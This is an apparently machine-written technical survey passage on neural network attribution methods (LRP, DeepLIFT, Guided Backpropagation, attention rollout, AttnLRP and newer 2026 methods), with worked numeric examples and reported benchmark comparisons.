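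Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ / zⱼ) · ∂S/∂aⱼ

For a ReLU, aⱼ/zⱼ equals the derivative, which is 1 when zⱼ is positive and 0 when it is negative. The sum is therefore the chain rule, and Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. The same step applies at every layer down to the pixels, so the epsilon rule has the same noise as gradient times input. *ECQx* (2021) describes this noise as growing with the depth of the network.

The equality does not hold for other activation functions. A sigmoid unit outputs about 0.5 when its input is close to 0, so at an input of 0.01 the ratio of output to input is about 50, while the derivative is 0.25. Relevance then concentrates on a few features, and Ancona and colleagues suggest that this is why the epsilon rule failed on their sigmoid networks.

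When a layer has biases, the epsilon rule's result depends on whether the denominator zⱼ includes them. For example, ReLU(x − 10) outputs 0.1 at x = 10.1, and gradient times input is 10.1. If zⱼ includes the bias, the epsilon rule also gives 10.1/0.1 × 0.1 = 10.1, and the bias receives the remaining −10. If zⱼ leaves the bias out, x receives 10.1/10.1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The attributions then add up to the score but no longer equal gradient times input.

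### DeepLIFT

The same example shows a weakness of gradients that Shrikumar and colleagues set out to fix. As x passes 10, gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10, although the output hardly changes. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) instead compares every unit with the value it takes on a baseline input. At each activation function, its Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the slope between the two:

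(f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′)

where z′ is the unit's input at the baseline. With a baseline of 0, DeepLIFT attributes 0.1 to x at 10.1, which is the whole change in the output.

DeepLIFT also handles flat regions, such as 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. Between the baseline of 0 and x = 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its average slope is 0.5. DeepLIFT attributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to x, which is again the whole change in the function's output.

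The Rescale rule can still assign zero to an input that affects the output. If a network computes min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the rule attributes the whole change in output to the smaller input. An alternative called RevealCancel handles positive and negative contributions separately. At (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), it attributes 0.5 to each input, as the Shapley rule does.

The choice of baseline matters here as it does for Integrated Gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues used zeros for handwritten digits, because their background pixels are zero. For DNA they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or several shuffled copies of the sequence.

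### Why a new layer needs a new rule

LRP's basic rules assume that a unit computes a weighted sum and then applies an activation function, so relevance can be divided among the inputs according to their terms in the sum. A product has no such terms. If a unit computes 2 × 3 = 6, setting either factor to zero removes the whole 6, and the formula gives no basis for dividing the relevance between them.

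Some convolutional networks contain local renormalisation layers, which divide each unit's value by a quantity computed from its neighbours. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) extends LRP to cover them. Residual networks add a block's input to its output, so the relevance must split between two routes. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) introduces a rule for this split. The attention layers of transformers need further rules.

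Gradients need no such additional rules, because calculus already defines the derivative of a product or a sum. Anyone who applies LRP to a new architecture has to choose a rule for each unfamiliar layer, and two reasonable choices can produce different relevance maps.

### Networks that compute the same function

The gradient is implementation invariant because the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever intermediate steps the network uses. LRP and DeepLIFT use slopes over larger steps, and the chain rule does not generally hold for these slopes once units have several inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues show that both methods can therefore give different attributions for networks that compute the same function.

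For the two networks where DeepLIFT gave (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1), the epsilon rule gives the same two attributions if its denominators leave out the biases. If they include the biases, it gives (3, −1) for both networks, because it then equals gradient times input. Whether LRP is implementation invariant therefore depends on the exact rule and on the network.

The z-plus rule can fail much more badly. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) starts with a grid of images and a classification head that can use only one of them. Adding two units to the head leaves its output unchanged but moves nearly all of the z-plus attribution to images the head cannot use.

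Suppose a small network's output is x₁ plus the contributions of two units that both copy x₂, one with an outgoing weight of 100 and the other with −100. These two contributions cancel, so the output is always x₁. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the z-plus rule counts only the positive contributions, 1 and 100. It therefore attributes 1/101 of the output to x₁ and 100/101 to x₂, even though x₂ has no effect on the output. The epsilon rule correctly attributes everything to x₁, because it also counts the −100, which cancels the 100.

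Batch normalisation causes the same kind of problem in ordinary networks. This layer subtracts a mean m from each value, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift h. After training, all four numbers are fixed, so a linear layer followed by batch normalisation is equivalent to a single linear layer. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) gives its weights and bias:

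w′ = c · w and b′ = c · (b − m) + h, where c = g / √(v + δ)

Here v is the variance and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

LRP can give different maps before and after this merger. Suppose a unit computes x₁ − x₂, which is −2 at (1, 3), and batch normalisation multiplies this by −1 to give 2. If the layers stay separate, the z-plus rule passes the relevance of 2 back to the linear layer, where only x₁ has a positive contribution, so x₁ receives all of it. The merged layer computes −x₁ + x₂, so x₂ receives all of it. The merged version is right, because x₂ raised the output and x₁ lowered it.

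*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) merges each normalisation layer with the nearest convolutional or fully connected layer before applying LRP. If a ReLU lies between the normalisation and the next linear layer, one must first swap the normalisation and the ReLU, which requires changing the threshold at which the ReLU switches on.

### How Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

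Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the clean outlines in Guided Backpropagation maps are mostly a partial copy of the input, though they look like evidence for a class.

They begin with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, all with random weights centred on zero. For each patch y of the image, the backward pass adds up the filters, multiplying each by the signal that arrives from above. The steps are then:

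1. The forward condition keeps only the filters w for which w · y is positive. These filters point in many directions, but all on the same side as y. When one averages them, the sideways parts cancel and a multiple of y remains.
2. The backward condition removes negative signals, so every remaining filter has a positive multiplier and the copies of y add up.
3. With enough filters, the sum for each patch approximates the patch itself, and the patches together reproduce the image. The choice of class changes only the multipliers, whose differences average out.

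The plain gradient meets only the forward condition. Its multipliers have both signs, so the copies of y cancel and leave noise. DeconvNet meets only the backward condition and also gives noise in this network. It stops doing so when max pooling is added, because pooling mostly selects active filters and so replaces the missing forward condition.

Small filters make the copy easy to produce. Nie and colleagues calculate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. A fully connected network, where every unit receives the whole image, produced a worse picture with 70,000 hidden units than the convolutional network did with 64 filters.

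Training makes the copy incomplete. First-layer filters learn to detect edges, so patches without edges activate few of them and disappear from the map. Later layers remove more of the background. This leaves an outline of the main object, which is also what people expect a good explanation to show.

The theorem covers only random weights. For trained networks, the argument relies on an approximation, supported by the finding that two randomly chosen units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have similar weight distributions. The experiments on the trained VGG-16 are more convincing. Across 10,000 images, the gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much more than the Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet maps did. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed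 greatly, while the other two maps stayed almost the same.

### Why z-plus maps stop depending on the class

LRP maps can have the same fault. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) reports that on AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, LRP marked the same foreground objects even when the class to be explained was chosen at random. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) traces this to the way the z-plus rule combines layers.

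Passing relevance down one layer with the z-plus rule amounts to multiplying it by a matrix. The matrix has no negative entries, and each column adds up to 1, because a unit divides all its relevance among the units below. Take three such matrices with two units in every layer:

- A₁ has columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5).
- A₂ has columns (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8).
- A₃ has columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8).

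A₁ is the layer nearest the image. The first column of each product is the map for a class whose relevance all starts at the first unit, and the second column is the corresponding map for the second unit.

| Product | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | Difference in each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 |
| A₁A₂ | (0.68, 0.32) | (0.56, 0.44) | 0.12 |
| A₁A₂A₃ | (0.644, 0.356) | (0.584, 0.416) | 0.06 |

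Each layer mixes the columns of the product so far, which brings them closer together. With matrices like these, the difference between the columns shrinks by a constant factor per layer, and ten layers with a factor of 0.4 would leave about 0.0001 of it. Once the columns point in the same direction, the matrix has rank 1 and every starting vector gives a multiple of the same map. Rescaling the map for display removes that factor. The map still varies from image to image because the matrices contain the activations.

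Negative entries can prevent this. Without biases, the epsilon rule also gives columns that add up to 1, but they can be (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying by a matrix with these columns triples the difference between the classes.

Sixt and colleagues prove that if a sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a limit, their product converges to rank 1, unless the limit has a column of zeros or two orthogonal columns. Fully connected layers meet the conditions for convergence. Convolutions with small overlapping filters converge more slowly across the image, and 1×1 convolutions converge only within each position.

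Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the paper also measured how far the convergence goes. It replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, passed both back and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. It used 200 images for each of three networks: a small one with six layers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

| Method | Backward rule | Loses information from later layers? |
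|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, LRP with ε = 0 | derivative | no |
| DeepLIFT | slopes from a baseline | no |
| Z-plus LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop | positive contributions only | yes |
| LRP with α = 2, β = 1 | both signs, positive ones weighted more | yes |
| LRP with α = 5, β = 4 | both signs, almost equal weight | yes, but less on VGG-16 |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | signal directions estimated from data | yes |
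| DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad | negative or small signals removed | yes |

The affected methods reached similarities of at least 0.99, except for LRP with α = 5 and β = 4 on VGG-16. The rank-1 theorem directly explains only the z-plus group. RectGrad passes a signal only if the signal's product with the activation exceeds a threshold. It and the two methods listed with it fail for reasons closer to those that Nie and colleagues give.

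DeepLIFT does not converge because positive and negative relevance can influence each other as they are propagated backward through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. Randomising the weights of later layers also separated the methods that converge from those that do not.

### Mixing the rules

LRP's developers recommend different rules for different parts of a network. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) noted that no single rule suits every model. A common mixture applies the epsilon rule to the fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule to the convolutional ones. Kohlbrenner and others, including some of LRP's developers, reported in 2019 that such mixtures made the maps more class-specific. On this view, the z-plus results show the problem with using one rule throughout.

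Sixt and colleagues tested the mixture and found that it only partly helps. In VGG-16, the epsilon rule preserves the differences between classes as relevance passes through the three fully connected layers, but the convolutional layers then converge as before. Changing the class can therefore make whole regions of the map brighter or darker, but it cannot change which details stand out within a region.

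In ResNet-50 the mixture does not solve the problem. Global average pooling sends the same signal to every position of the last convolutional layer, so the choice of class cannot give one region more weight than another there. The last feature maps are only 7 by 7, and a few 3 by 3 convolutions can mix nearly all the cells. The reply from LRP's developers is therefore reasonable for networks like VGG-16 but much weaker for residual networks.

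*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* proposes another remedy, which is to subtract a map for all the other classes from the map for one class. This brings out whatever difference remains, but Sixt and colleagues point out that the relevance still converges as it is propagated back toward the input.

### The alignment account

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proposes a single explanation for the behavior of Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad, z-plus LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition. All four methods remove terms from the backward pass, which makes the signal at each layer more similar to that layer's activations. Zheng and colleagues call this a negative filtering rule.

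They prove that in a random network with one hidden layer, any such rule approximately reproduces the input. Nie and colleagues assumed Gaussian weights, but this proof requires only that the weights be equally likely to point in any direction. They also prove that in deeper networks, if the signal at a hidden layer already matches the activations there, the map below it matches the input better than it would with a random signal. The similarity therefore builds up from layer to layer. Randomising the later weights does not stop this, so the map hardly changes.

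Zheng and colleagues tested their account against both earlier theories on VGG16:

- **Against Nie and colleagues**, they drew random weights from a ring, which is not Gaussian but favours no direction. The maps matched the input about as well as with Gaussian weights. Weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 for each entry, which do favour some directions, did clearly worse.
- **Against Sixt and colleagues**, they set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomising them. The maps lost much of their content, which the authors take as evidence against the claim that later layers have no influence.

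The ring experiment shows that the new theorem applies more widely, but it does not contradict the old theorem, which does not cover other weights. The removal experiment is also less decisive than it looks, because setting most weights to zero can create columns of zeros or orthogonal columns, and the rank-1 theorem excludes both. The better argument for the alignment account is that it also covers Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad, which do not multiply non-negative matrices.

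The account fits trained networks less well. The theorem for deeper networks assumes that each layer's weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long. Random weights nearly satisfy this assumption, but the trained VGG16's weights deviated from it more, and its maps matched the input less closely.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show which parts of the input the network uses, not how much each pixel contributed to a class. They apply this reading to a photograph of a loupe that the network labelled "tub". When they started the backward pass from successively later layers, colour and background faded while a drain and a human figure remained. They attribute the error to the drain. The maps can show what information remains at each layer, but the link between the drain and "tub" is the researchers' interpretation.

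## Attention networks

Transformers, which are used in most current language models and many image classifiers, multiply activations together and rescale them, so backward rules written for weighted sums and ReLUs can't be applied unchanged. Transformers also compute attention weights, which are only one of the quantities that determine the output, although they can look like an explanation of it.

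### The transformer block

A transformer updates its token vectors in a series of blocks. In a language model, each token stands for a word or part of a word instead of an image patch. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, write a block as two steps:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x_next = x′ + feedforward(x′)

For the attention step, the block multiplies each token by three learned matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j, and softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The output for token i is the weighted sum of the values:

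aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) and oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices, and a linear layer combines their outputs.

The feed-forward layer is a small fully connected network that processes each token separately. It often replaces ReLU with GELU, which is smooth and can output negative values. The attention and feed-forward steps each add their input to their output, which is called a residual connection. Before each step, layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation. In a standard vision transformer, the classification token passes through one more LayerNorm and then a linear classifier.

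### What a map of attention weights leaves out

An attention map shows the weights aᵢⱼ but not the value vectors they multiply. Suppose the classification token attends to three tokens, and the output has two entries, o₁ and o₂. Class A's score is 2o₁ − o₂, and class B's is 2o₂ − o₁.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Value vector | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, 2) | |
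| Contribution to class A | 0 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Contribution to class B | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Token 1 gets 70 per cent of the attention and contributes nothing, because its value vector is zero. The attention map is also the same for both classes, although token 2 supports class A and counts against class B.

Token 1 does have an indirect effect. The attention weights must add up to 1, so it takes attention away from the other tokens. Without it, their weights would rise to 2/3 and 1/3, and the score of class A would rise from 0.8 to 2.67. Token 1 should therefore get an attribution of zero if the explanation treats the attention weights as fixed, and a negative attribution if it doesn't.

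Attention maps omit the feed-forward layers too. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) cites research that located factual knowledge in the feed-forward neurons of language models. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which transformers performed surprisingly well when fixed patterns replaced the learned attention.

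### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers have argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions since Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention on a range of language tasks in *Attention is not Explanation*. The learned weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and very different weights could give equivalent predictions. Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention modules do not provide meaningful explanations.

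Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on how the term is defined, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They proposed four tests for recurrent networks, including a comparison with uniform weights and a check on how much attention varies between training runs. Alternative attention weights did exist, but they performed poorly in a diagnostic test built on frozen weights from trained models, so the learned weights contained something that the alternatives lacked.

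The existence of alternative attention weights is, by itself, weak evidence that the original weights misrepresent the computation. For example, if two tokens have the same value vector, moving attention from one to the other doesn't change the output. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply doesn't show that the weights rank inputs by their effect on the prediction. For that narrower purpose, the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace found are still a problem, and the example of the zero value vector shows how they can arise.

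In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention correlates well with importance, and tested whether showing it to people increased their trust in and reliance on the model. They concluded from these experiments that attention cannot serve as an explanation, though trust is different from faithfulness. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the more limited use of noticing when a model attends to parts of the data already known to be wrong. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still describes the question as open, and notes that some heads specialise in particular grammatical relations.

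### Attention rollout

Attention in later blocks is especially hard to interpret because each token already contains information from the others. A high weight on the fifth token need not mean that the fifth word mattered. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. It averages the heads in each block, mixes the result with the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the matrices:

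Â = 0.5 · A + 0.5 · I

Rollout = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁

Each entry of the matrix product is the sum of the weights of all paths from an input token to a final token, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it. For an image classifier, one arranges the classification token's row as a grid.

Rollout assumes that an attention weight is the proportion of information that one token passes to another, and that these proportions combine linearly. It weights the residual connection and the attention output equally, whatever their actual sizes, and ignores value vectors and feed-forward layers. In the three-token example, it would still rank token 1 highest.

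Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, and rollout had 0.71. Attention flow, a related method that treats the attention weights as pipe capacities, had 0.70.

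The improvement was much smaller on DistilBERT, a language model trained for sentiment classification, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because of the simplifying assumptions. They also warn that in models where tokens can attend only to earlier ones, such as most text generators, rollout is biased towards the start of the text unless one corrects for this.

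Recent work interprets rollout more narrowly. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden vectors change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) prefers it to gradient methods for showing how a vision transformer routes information, but notes that it does not distinguish between classes.

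### Adding the class to rollout

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made rollout class-specific. For each block b, they compute the gradient of the chosen class score with respect to the attention weights, ∇Aᵇ, and the relevance of those weights, Rᵇ, which they obtain by a form of LRP. They then replace rollout's matrices with

Āᵇ = I + mean over heads of (∇Aᵇ ⊙ Rᵇ)⁺

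where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and ⁺ sets negative results to zero. As in rollout, the map is the classification token's row of the product of these matrices.

Chefer and colleagues first had to adapt LRP. Its z-plus rule assumes that activations are never negative, but GELU can output negative values, so they kept only the terms where the product of activation and weight is positive. Residual connections also caused a problem, because they can split relevance into parts that grow enormously over many layers, even though the total stays correct. For example, if a connection adds 1,001 and −1,000 to get 1, a relevance of 1 splits into 1,001 and −1,000. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two branches so that neither has a total larger than the relevance being divided.

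The final map still omits evidence against the class. Achtibat and colleagues also point out that multiplying gradients by relevance gives a result closer to squared relevance than to an additive contribution. Chefer and colleagues later dropped the relevance factor, keeping only the gradient and the attention weight, and found that this made the maps more faithful in models that combine two inputs through attention.

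### Why rules for ReLU networks fail

In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the score, and gradient times input therefore adds up to the score. Euler's theorem gives the general rule. If multiplying the input by any positive number c multiplies the output by cᵏ, then f(cx) = cᵏ f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = k · f(x)

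| Operation | Effect of doubling the input | Sum of gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU layers without biases | output doubles (k = 1) | the output |
| Product of two activations | output quadruples (k = 2) | twice the output |
| Layer normalisation | output stays the same (k = 0) | zero |

Multiplying a token by 2 doubles both its deviations from the mean and its standard deviation, so LayerNorm's output stays the same, as does anything later layers compute from that output alone. Gradient times input at the LayerNorm's input therefore adds up to zero, however high the class score is. Cosine similarity between embeddings has the same property.

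A simpler version called RMSNorm divides the values by their root mean square without subtracting the mean. For the vector (1, 7), the root mean square is 5 and the output is (0.2, 1.4). If the score is the second output, 1.4, gradient times input gives attributions of (−0.028, 0.028). These are tiny and sum to zero, even though the second input produced the entire score.

In practice, LayerNorm adds a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that the share of relevance that survives one LayerNorm is

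ε / (ε + variance)

With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this is about one millionth. A vision transformer has a LayerNorm directly before its classifier, so nearly all of the total disappears at the first backward step.

Attention causes two more problems. First, it multiplies weights by values, so an explanation can count the same output twice, once for the weight and once for the value. Second, softmax outputs don't scale simply with the inputs. When all N inputs are zero, each output is 1/N, so part of the output does not come from the inputs. Ali and colleagues show that gradient times input loses or gains relevance in an attention head whenever the matching scores vary together with the token vectors. This is likely, since the head computes the scores from those vectors.

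### Treating weights and scales as constants

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation in each LayerNorm as constants during the explanation. With its weights constant, an attention head is a linear layer from values to outputs. In the RMSNorm example, fixing the divisor at 5 gives (0, 1.4), which adds up to the score. A programmer only has to stop the gradient at these points and then compute gradient times input.

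They tested the method by starting from an empty text and adding words in order of relevance, then measuring the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. On the SST-2 film reviews, the area was 0.713 for rollout, 0.847 for plain gradient times input and 0.908 for the new method. Most of the improvement came from freezing the LayerNorms, which alone gave 0.907, while freezing only the attention weights gave 0.855. On the IMDB reviews, freezing only the attention weights did slightly worse than plain gradient times input, at 0.911 against 0.920.

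An explanation that treats attention weights as fixed shows what the tokens contributed given where the model attended, but not why it attended there. No relevance passes through the weights to the queries and keys, and token 1 in the earlier example gets zero relevance.

### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues pass relevance through the attention weights as well. Their method, AttnLRP, keeps Ali and colleagues' treatment of normalisation and adds two rules. When two activations multiply, each gets half the relevance. For softmax, with inputs zᵢ and outputs aᵢ, the rule is

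R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ · Σⱼ R(aⱼ))

In the three-token example, the attention weights get half of class A's score, split into 0 for token 1, 0.5 for token 2 and −0.1 for token 3. The weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 could come from matching scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Token 1's matching score then gets a relevance of 1.95 × (0 − 0.7 × 0.4), or about −0.5. A negative value makes sense because token 1 draws attention away from the others. But subtracting 1.95 from all three matching scores would make this relevance zero without changing the weights or the output.

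To measure faithfulness, Achtibat and colleagues removed inputs once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two output curves. The last column of the table gives the result of a different test, the share of questions for which the most relevant token lay within the correct answer in the text.

| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions |
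|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 |
| Chefer and colleagues, gradient only | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 |
| Ali and colleagues | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

Rollout did worse than random on both LLaMA tasks. AttnLRP did best throughout, but its large lead on the vision transformer came mainly from using LRP's gamma rule in the linear layers. With that rule, Ali and colleagues' method scored 6.06, compared with 6.19 for AttnLRP.

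You et al. found that AttnLRP's equal split makes relevance depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, computing (2 × 3) × 4 gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while 2 × (3 × 4) gives 12, 6 and 6. They built two attention networks without softmax that computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order. The correlation between the two networks' AttnLRP attributions was 0.79, whereas implementation invariance would require 1.

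You et al. compared the methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when one word is hidden. On SST reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for Ali et al.'s method and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. You et al. blame AttnLRP's softmax rule, particularly in the middle and later layers. When attention is nearly uniform, a local approximation can miss the large effect of removing a word.

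Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard. In the product 2 × 3 × 4, it gives every factor the full 24, so its scores add up to three times the output. The results still show that AttnLRP's advantage depends on the test, and that following relevance through more of the network does not always improve an explanation.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method applied LRP rules inside the attention blocks but not to the activation functions in the feed-forward layers. AttnLRP handles these functions with a rule that passes all of a unit's relevance straight through. According to *Revisiting LRP*, however, LRP methods for transformers had entirely overlooked the positional encoding, which gives the network each token's position, and so lost the relevance that belongs to position.

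### Two methods from 2026

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, start from the same idea of freezing parts of the network. They write each layer as a matrix that depends on the input, L(x), multiplied by the input, plus a constant bias. By the product rule, its derivative has two parts:

derivative = L(x) + (change in L(x)) · x

The first part is what the layer does to this input, and the second is how the layer itself would change if the input changed. DAVE keeps only the first part. This removes much of the noise but leaves a grid pattern caused by cutting the image into patches. To suppress the grid, DAVE makes 50 slightly rotated copies of the image with added noise, computes a map for each, rotates the maps back and averages them.

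On the vision transformer DeiT-III, the strongest point of DAVE's map fell inside the object for 65.8 per cent of images, compared with 53.8 per cent for AttnLRP. On ViT-B/16 the scores were closer, at 60.2 and 58.4 per cent, and the method of Chefer and colleagues placed slightly more of its total attribution inside the object's box than DAVE did. These scores measure how well a map matches the object's location. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns they filter out contribute to the model's behaviour, so a cleaner map may omit something the network uses. In their faithfulness test, which removed the least important pixels first, the class probability fell most slowly with DAVE.

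*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes backward attribution as a game between two players, who move from the output towards the input one unit at a time. When a move crosses a negative weight, the turn passes to the opponent. This keeps evidence for the output separate from evidence against it. An input's attribution depends on how much weight the paths reaching it carry for each player. When the players choose units in proportion to their contributions, the attributions in a ReLU network are exactly those of LRP's alpha-beta rule. A "temperature" setting below 1 makes the players favour the strongest paths. In transformers, the method holds attention weights and LayerNorm statistics fixed, as Ali and colleagues do.

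The paper compares methods on 565 test images with ViT-B/16. After tuning for localisation, the game method scored 0.711 for the share of attribution inside the object, significantly ahead of every earlier method, including DAVE. AttnLRP scored 0.644. The game method's lead came from the tuning, since it scored 0.509 at the standard temperature of 1 with no other changes. AttnLRP was still more faithful in tests that removed important pixels. According to the paper, concentrating on a few routes can drop evidence outside the object that the network used.

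### One explanation for each module

Some networks combine attention with other mechanisms. *Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, 2026) explains AddGraph, a network for detecting unusual links in a series of graphs, such as records of who messaged whom. AddGraph has three modules: a graph attention network that combines each person's history with the current links, an attention module that summarises the last few time steps, and a recurrent unit that carries older history forward.

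Nekka and colleagues argue that a complete explanation must answer a separate question for each module: which neighbours, which recent step and which older snapshot led to the alarm. They use three methods:

- For neighbours, they multiply each current link by the gradient of the anomaly score.
- For recent steps, they read the attention weights directly.
- For older history, they compute the size of the gradient with respect to each earlier hidden state.

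For one link with an anomaly score of 0.99, the first method marked only the two people the link connected, and the third pointed to a snapshot four steps before the recent window.

They tested the method on messages between 1,899 members of an online student community. The older snapshots it selected had an average effect of 0.127 on the score, against 0.074 for randomly chosen ones. For neighbours, it did no better than a plain gradient, because most people had so few links that the explanation often included all of them.

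The evidence for the attention part is weakest. Nekka and colleagues are right that the attention weights are "exactly faithful" to the model's own weighting, but the weights don't show how much each vector contributes, because that also depends on the vector itself. AddGraph's window also had only two steps, and the trained model weighted them almost equally, so there was little to explain.

Separate attributions keep a strong signal in one module from hiding the others. But the three methods use different scales, and two of them make their values add up to 1 regardless of how much their module affects the score. So an analyst can learn which neighbour and which snapshot mattered most, but not whether the current links or the history mattered more.

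## How the classification head changes the map

An attribution map can change even if every layer before the classification head stays the same. Softmax uses only the differences between class scores, so all the scores can shift by the same amount without changing any probability. Most attribution methods explain a single class score, so their maps vary with that score.

### Two heads with the same predictions

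Let a be the feature vector that reaches a linear classification head, and wₖ the weights for class k, so that Sₖ = wₖ · a. Adding the same vector v to the weights of every class adds v · a to every score, and this amount cancels in softmax:

exp(Sₖ + v · a) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ + v · a) = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ) = Pₖ

Suppose the features are (2, 1) and the two classes have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table shows the effect of adding v = (−1, 3) to both weight vectors, with gradient times input as the attribution method.

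| | Original head | Shifted head |
|---|---|---|
| Class weights | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 3) and (−1, 4) |
| Class scores | 2 and 1 | 3 and 2 |
| Probabilities | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Attribution for class 1's score | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Attribution for class 2's score | (0, 1) | (−2, 4) |
| Attribution for the difference, S₁ − S₂ | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

Class 1's score comes entirely from the first feature in the original head and entirely from the second in the shifted head. Both attributions satisfy completeness and describe their own score correctly. Setting each feature to zero in turn gives the same numbers, so the problem is not limited to gradients. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent it, because the two heads compute different scores and agree only after softmax. The attribution for the difference between the scores is the same for both heads because v cancels.

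### Moving a map on purpose

The added amount need not be linear. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function g(x) of the input to all the class scores changes the gradient of every score by the gradient of g, while the probabilities and the training loss stay the same. They conclude that a single class score and its gradient are meaningless on their own.

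Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified the image classifier VGG19. They added up the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score. Grad-CAM for "soccer ball" then highlighted the top left corner of the photograph instead of the ball. When they applied Grad-CAM to the probability instead of the score, the modification did not change the map.

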